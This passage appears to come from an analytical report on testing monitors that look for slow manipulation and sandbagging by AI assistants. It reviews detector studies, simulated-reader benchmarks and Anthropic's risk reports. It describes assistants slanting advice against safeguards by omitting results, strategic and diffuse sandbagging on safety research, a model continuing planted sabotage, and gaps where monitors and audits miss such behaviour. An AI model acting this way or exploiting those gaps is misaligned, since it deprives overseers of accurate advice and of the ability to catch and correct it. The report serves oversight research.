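The chatbot in that study was always manipulative, so the experiment didn't test how the same warnings would affect honest advice. They might well weaken it too, since participants who saw them rated the chatbot as less capable, reliable and ethical, and were less inclined to act on its advice. If a false warning also cut the influence of good advice by 78%, a monitor that is right in one alarm out of six, like the classifier applied earlier to the invented month, would weaken five pieces of good advice for every slanted one.

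Whether that is acceptable depends on the advice. A few unnecessary doubts about a model's release plan may waste a day. But an assistant's criticism of a safeguard is often correct, and it is also the kind of message most likely to trigger a monitor that looks for slant against safeguards. A team that learns to discount such criticism will keep poor safeguards while believing they work.

The easiest responses to defend are those that would also improve honest advice. For example, asking which settings the assistant tried, or whether a test is still required, takes a minute and insults nobody. Labelling a message "manipulative" is harder to defend because the evidence usually can't support it.

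A company can also learn how useful its alarms are by recording what each check finds. If 30 thorough checks of one kind of alarm find nothing, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten alarms of that kind lead to something a check can find. The quick question may then be the right response to that kind of alarm, and the reviewers can spend the 20 hours on another decision.

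## Testing the monitoring and judging a developer's claims for it

Past alarms show how often a monitor was right when it raised one, but not how many cases it missed. To estimate that, a company has to tell an assistant to manipulate its readers, mix the resulting messages with honest ones, and count what the monitor catches. If the test is badly designed, a useless monitor can look almost perfect.

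### Deciding which cases are slanted

To check the monitor's scores, the tester needs to know which copies of the assistant actually tried to manipulate readers. The easiest method is to tell some copies to steer readers against a safeguard and others to advise honestly, then label each copy by its instructions. But some labels may be wrong because an assistant may not follow its instructions, as happened with some of the chatbot's replies in the *AI Watchdog* experiment.

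The tester could instead label the tactics in the text. People often disagree about the labels, as the two raters in Smith and colleagues' study did. Akbulut and colleagues also found that manipulative wording was a poor guide to influence.

The change in the reader's views is closest to what a company cares about, but honest advice changes people's minds too. People also answer the same question differently on different days, so some of the change has nothing to do with the assistant.

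A test can avoid much of this trouble by using questions with known answers. In the invented safeguard memos, the full record shows six failures in 48 tests, or 12.5%. A tester could give honest memos to some volunteers and slanted ones to others, then ask both groups how often the safeguard fails. Honest memos should bring answers close to 12.5%, however persuasive the memos are, while slanted ones should pull answers toward zero. The distance from 12.5% therefore measures how much the memos misled people, rather than only how much they changed people's minds.

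This works less well for the planning case, where a required test gradually came to be called a "schedule risk", because nobody knows whether the test was worth four days. The tester could instead ask volunteers whether the test is still a condition for going ahead.

### Honest conversations of the same length

The honest messages need as much care as the slanted ones, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* shows. Its simplest detector combines three signals: how far a conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. On a public collection of 1,800 conversations, it separated 750 gradual attacks from the other 1,050 with an AUROC above 0.999.

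However, all 750 multi-turn attacks had three user turns and all the other conversations had one, so counting the turns was enough to get a perfect AUROC of 1. Many of the one-turn conversations were direct attacks, so the test could not show how the detector would treat ordinary users.

The researchers recognized this and compared the same attacks with 132 harmless conversations that also had three user turns. The AUROC fell to 0.083, whereas guessing would have given 0.5. When an attack was paired with a harmless conversation, the detector scored the harmless one higher about 92% of the time. To catch 90% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 98% of the harmless conversations.

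The cause was the signal that measured how far a conversation had moved from its starting point. A one-turn conversation can't move, so it scored almost zero, and any three-turn attack looked suspicious by comparison. But people chatting normally change the subject a lot, while someone pursuing a harmful goal tends to stay on topic. Once the normal conversations were as long as the attacks, the detector mostly flagged people who changed the subject.

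A company could easily make the same mistake. The slanted series in its test will tend to be longer than the honest ones, because gradual influence takes time, and will contain more criticism of safeguards. A monitor could then do well on the test by flagging long projects, or any criticism at all. The honest series should therefore match the slanted ones in length and topic. Some should come from an assistant that argues against a safeguard because the safeguard really is poor, and that gives all the evidence.

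Even carefully matched harmful and harmless conversations can differ in incidental ways that affect a detector's scores. The researchers also built 1,200 eight-turn conversations, matching each harmful type with harmless counterparts on similar topics. In one type, a user collected facts about a person. The harmful versions used invented names, while the harmless ones used the names of famous people such as Marie Curie, which the software recognized more often. The simple detector therefore scored the harmless versions higher, with an AUROC of 0.159.

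A useful precaution is to run the test first with a crude measure, such as the number of messages or of negative recommendations. If that measure scores nearly as well as the monitor, the test needs rebuilding.

### Whether the result carries over

The researchers also trained a small neural network on the three signals. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on their eight-turn conversations, but this fell to 0.829 after they had a language model reword the templates behind both the training and the test conversations. Part of the first result had come from recognizing stock phrases. They then tested the network on a type of attack left out of its training. When that type was requests broken into innocent-looking pieces, its AUROC was 0.447, slightly worse than guessing.

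A later version, trained only on artificial conversations, was good at ranking human-written attacks above harmless conversations (AUROC 0.919). But at the cut-off chosen on the artificial data, it caught only 21% of those attacks, while flagging 1.8% of harmless conversations. A company that tests its monitor on invented cases should expect its cut-off to transfer poorly to real conversations, and should reset it using its own honest traffic.

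### The figures to report

AUROC summarizes every possible cut-off, but a company uses only one. A good report therefore gives the share of slanted series caught at a stated false-alarm rate. A reader who has all three figures can check whether they fit together, because

share of slanted cases missed × false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − AUROC.

On the three-turn conversations, the researchers report that one trained detector caught 90% of attacks while flagging 45% of harmless conversations, which is far too many false alarms for everyday use. They also report an AUROC of 0.992, which is too high for those figures. Every missed attack scores below the cut-off and every false alarm scores above it, so at least 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5% of attack-harmless pairs would be in the wrong order, and the AUROC could not be above 0.955. If the AUROC is right, the detector must have caught at least 98% of the attacks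 at that cut-off, perhaps because many scores were nearly identical or the cut-off came from other data.

The number of series matters more than the number of messages. If a company tests a monitor on 10,000 honest messages from 20 projects and no project sets off an alarm, it has 20 results. It can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of honest projects would set one off. If the monitor catches all ten slanted projects in a test, the company can be 95% confident only that the monitor catches at least 74% of similar ones.

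The figure that testers most often leave out is how much influence gets through before anyone responds. In the invented month, CUSUM, the running total that resets at zero, raised its alarm after about 114 of the 500 slanted messages, or 23%. If the 500 are spread over 20 working days and a review takes five more, the assistant will have sent another 125 by the time the team hears of the problem, bringing the share sent to 48%. A team that made its decision in the first week would get the warning too late.

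This figure should also include missed series, counted at 100%. Suppose one monitor catches 60% of slanted series after a quarter of the messages, and another catches 90% after half. On average, both let 55% of the slanted messages through, even though the first is faster when it does catch a series.

### Tests with a simulated reader

Testing monitors on people is slow, so researchers often have a second model play the person. *CogManip* does this in 1,000 scenarios, written with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, on subjects such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. Each scenario gives the simulated user a personality and a dilemma, and the assistant a hidden instruction about what to aim for. The two models then talk for four turns.

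The researchers tested 13 assistants across 13,000 conversations. GPT-4o played every user and judged every conversation, using both the assistant's replies and its private reasoning to score 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Four assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, so a capable model doesn't necessarily score high.

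These scores show what a model does when an instruction pushes it toward a goal, not how often it would manipulate anyone without such an instruction. The judge also had the model's written reasons, which a company's monitor may lack because a model can steer people without writing down why.

The researchers also rated how well each simulated user kept its independence. Averaged by model and scenario type, these ratings fell sharply as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation is weaker evidence that manipulation worked than it appears, because each of the 65 points averages 200 conversations, which removes most of the variation between individuals. The same model also played the user and scored the conversation, so the way it represents people's reactions to pressure may have influenced both the manipulation scores and the independence ratings.

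Strategic sandbagging was among the most common tactics, yet users who faced more of it appeared slightly more independent (a correlation of 0.34). Sandbagging may have little effect, or the measure may miss its effect, because a user who never learns that an option exists has nothing to resist and will seem perfectly independent while choosing among the remaining options. A measure of resistance could therefore miss the main problem with slanted advice to operators.

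Simulated users are still useful for testing whether a monitor raises an alarm, since a company can run hundreds of long series of messages overnight. But they can't show whether an engineer would have opened the logs, or how much the engineer would have come to trust the AI after three months of good advice.

### Predicting how far real people move

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether models can estimate from a conversation how much it changed someone's mind. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some talked to an ordinary assistant. For others, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, either harmful or good for the user, and told it to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related statement from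 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers first applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. Almost all of the resulting scores were uncorrelated with how far people moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The exception was a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of 0.14.

They then gave four models the conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, much better than the detectors did. GPT-4o did best, but its predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Telling the models about each person's background and personality didn't reliably improve the predictions.

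The models' errors were still large. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have been off by nearly 16, because that is how far people moved on average, in either direction. The other three models did barely better than that, or no better. Newer models may improve, but probably only up to a point, because some of the movement is likely to come from people placing a slider slightly differently the second time.

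Averaging over many conversations would remove most of the random error but not a model's tendency to estimate too high or too low. This bias ranged from 1.3 points too low to 2.8 points too high when the models didn't have personal details. A monitor that estimated influence this way might detect an assistant that moved people by ten points per conversation, but not one that moved them by one point a week.

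Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, avoided high-stakes subjects, and had participants judge personal questions, not research findings. Their result is still a reason for caution about simulated readers, because GPT-4o, which plays the user in *CogManip*, had only modest success in their study at predicting what real people would do.

### Anthropic's case on diffuse sandbagging

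A developer's claim about its own monitoring raises the same issues, but readers can see less of the evidence. Anthropic publishes the most detailed claims described here. Its risk reports consider several ways a model could cause serious harm, including diffuse sandbagging on safety research. For each, the company lists the reasons it thinks the risk is low and rates how much reassurance each reason gives. The table compares Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, with the April update on Claude Mythos Preview.

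| Reason for thinking the risk is low | February, Claude Opus 4.6 | April, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Strong | Moderate |
| People take part in the work or check it | Weak | Moderate |
| Monitoring would catch it | Weak | Weak |
| Training rewards good work on similar tasks | Weak | Weak |
| Overall risk from all routes | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |

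Anthropic doesn't claim that its monitors would catch slow sandbagging. In April, its best guess was that they would detect most kinds of misaligned behavior in an individual transcript, apart from strategic sandbagging. It thought a model that sandbagged regularly would probably mention this in its reasoning at some point, but warned that a model might also sandbag without any relevant reasoning for the monitors to find.

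The monitoring figures come mostly from tests of harmful actions or openly misaligned reasoning. One monitor flagged 96% of conversations in which an agent secretly worked on a second task, and 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found one strategy that the monitors almost never caught. These results are useful for judging how well monitors detect concentrated acts, but a company shouldn't quote them as evidence of how well monitors detect slanted advice.

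Some of the tests were also very small. A second stage discards 95% of what the main monitor flags. To test it, staff added five bad transcripts to a day's traffic, and it passed on four. With so small a sample, the true share it passes on could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. It failed to pass on two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because it prioritized more dangerous behavior. A filter like that might well discard a mildly one-sided memo.

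The case therefore rests mainly on the model's character and the people who check its work. Evidence about character comes partly from audits, in which investigators look for bad behavior before release. Anthropic has tested its audits on models it deliberately made misbehave. In one exercise with an older model, an automated audit identified seven of ten planted quirks. One of the three it missed was a form of research sandbagging that looked like ordinary weakness. In the latest exercise, a model added bugs to code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this, but the monitoring caught it.

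One test also provided some direct evidence of a problem. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a research project that already contained small acts of undermining, and the model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. The setup was artificial because the model had not started the undermining, but it is close to what diffuse sandbagging would look like.

### Whether anyone would notice

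Anthropic's main argument is that sandbagging frequent enough to matter would be noticeable. It goes as follows:

1. A single act of sandbagging is easy to carry out and looks like an honest mistake.
2. One such act does little damage, so a model would have to sandbag very often to hold back safety research.
3. Researchers pay close attention to the quality of the model's work, and would notice if it were often bad.
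4. Sandbagging that nobody notices is therefore probably too rare or too mild to matter much.

This argument is reasonable for poor work. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of a type of task and sandbagging raises this to 20%. It would then fail 40 of 200 tasks instead of 20, while chance usually changes the count by only about four. Staff who kept count would see the increase, and many would notice it without counting.

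But they need to know that 10% is normal. If safety tasks are harder than the tasks used for comparison, 20% might be what an honest model achieves. Anthropic said in February that it was not confident it could detect sandbagging from unusually bad performance in some areas of research, because the areas differ so much in difficulty. Its April discussion of the same risk doesn't repeat this caveat.

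The argument is much weaker for slanted advice, because the second and third steps both fail. The advice doesn't have to be frequent, since leaving out six results in six weeks was enough to hide the problem in the safeguard memos. It also doesn't look bad. The memos were clear and every number in them was correct, so a researcher who paid close attention to quality would have been pleased with them. Sharma and colleagues found something similar among the public, who gave unusually good ratings to conversations that seemed to leave them with false beliefs.

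The claim covers slanted advice, because Anthropic counts false conclusions as sandbagging. Staff validate important results, which gives some protection, but nobody validates the decision to list a test under "schedule risks".

The company's estimate also allows for considerable damage. In April it expected that selective sandbagging would neither lead staff to fundamentally wrong conclusions about a whole project nor more than quadruple the time needed to build a particular experiment or safeguard, so a two-week experiment could still take eight weeks. The estimate covers only projects that are the main priority of at least one employee, but a safeguard that nobody is mainly responsible for may be the easiest to persuade a team to drop.

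The argument from noticing depends on somebody reading the transcripts, and recent experience shows that even blatant behavior can go unnoticed when nobody does. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress discusses the company's cybersecurity tests, in which its models broke into real systems. According to the letter, Anthropic itself reported that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. This isn't a fair test of how Anthropic monitors its staff's everyday use, because that monitoring did not cover most evaluations.

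### How the claims have changed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), the company's first report of this kind, covered the models it had deployed that summer and put their sabotage risk at very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that claim for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR (2026) later reviewed a report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR unredacted text both times, so the reviewers could check evidence that the public can't see.

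February's report also looked outside the company, considering whether a model could sabotage decisions inside major governments. This is close to the operator's problem on a larger scale. Anthropic again rated monitoring as weak and relied instead on the model's lack of inclination to do this and its limited access. The April update did not cover use outside the company because only a few customers had Mythos Preview.

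The next full report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic later explained in the technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Those incidents were concentrated acts, so the new rating doesn't mean that the company found more slow manipulation or got better at looking for it.

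Anthropic's reassurances in its reports rest partly on limits on what its models can do. In April, Anthropic knew of weaknesses in its monitoring, including gaps in coverage, and left the details out of the public version of its report. It thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them because the model had no information about them and no chance to practice against the monitors. Its tests also suggested that the model could not reliably carry out complex covert tasks.

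This kind of reassurance will probably weaken as models improve, even if the monitoring gets no worse, because influencing a team over time takes planning and a good sense of what people will accept. Both are likely to improve with general ability.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* dealt with rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or control. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary, it explicitly left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence on slow manipulation. The summary gives a catch rate above 80% for monitors in artificial scenarios, but that figure isn't evidence about risks the report left out.

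The figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind described earlier don't resolve the question either. OpenAI counted the conversations that set off alerts, which doesn't show how many should have. DeepMind's experiments measured how well a model could manipulate members of the public, not whether the company would notice one manipulating its staff.

### Questions to ask about a claim

Someone reading a developer's claim that it would detect slow manipulation can ask the following:

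- **How many messages did each bad case in the test contain?** If one message was enough to prove the case, the test was about concentrated acts.
- **What were the honest cases like?** They should be as long as the bad ones and include justified criticism of safeguards.
- **How many separate projects or conversations did the developer test?** Ten thousand messages from one project are a single case.
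- **What did the monitor catch at the cut-off the company really uses?** The answer should cover the whole process, including any filter between the monitor and the reviewers.
- **How much of the influence came before somebody acted?** An alarm after the decision may help to reverse it, but it didn't protect the decision.
- **Have the auditors ever found a model that someone had trained to slant its advice?** A claim that the model wouldn't try depends on audits that could tell if it did.
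- **Which parts of the argument would still hold for a more capable model?** Human checking may also weaken as staff come to trust the model's work.
- **Did outside reviewers see the withheld evidence, and did they accept the reasoning?** A reviewer can agree that the risk is low and still think the developer's monitoring had little to do with it.
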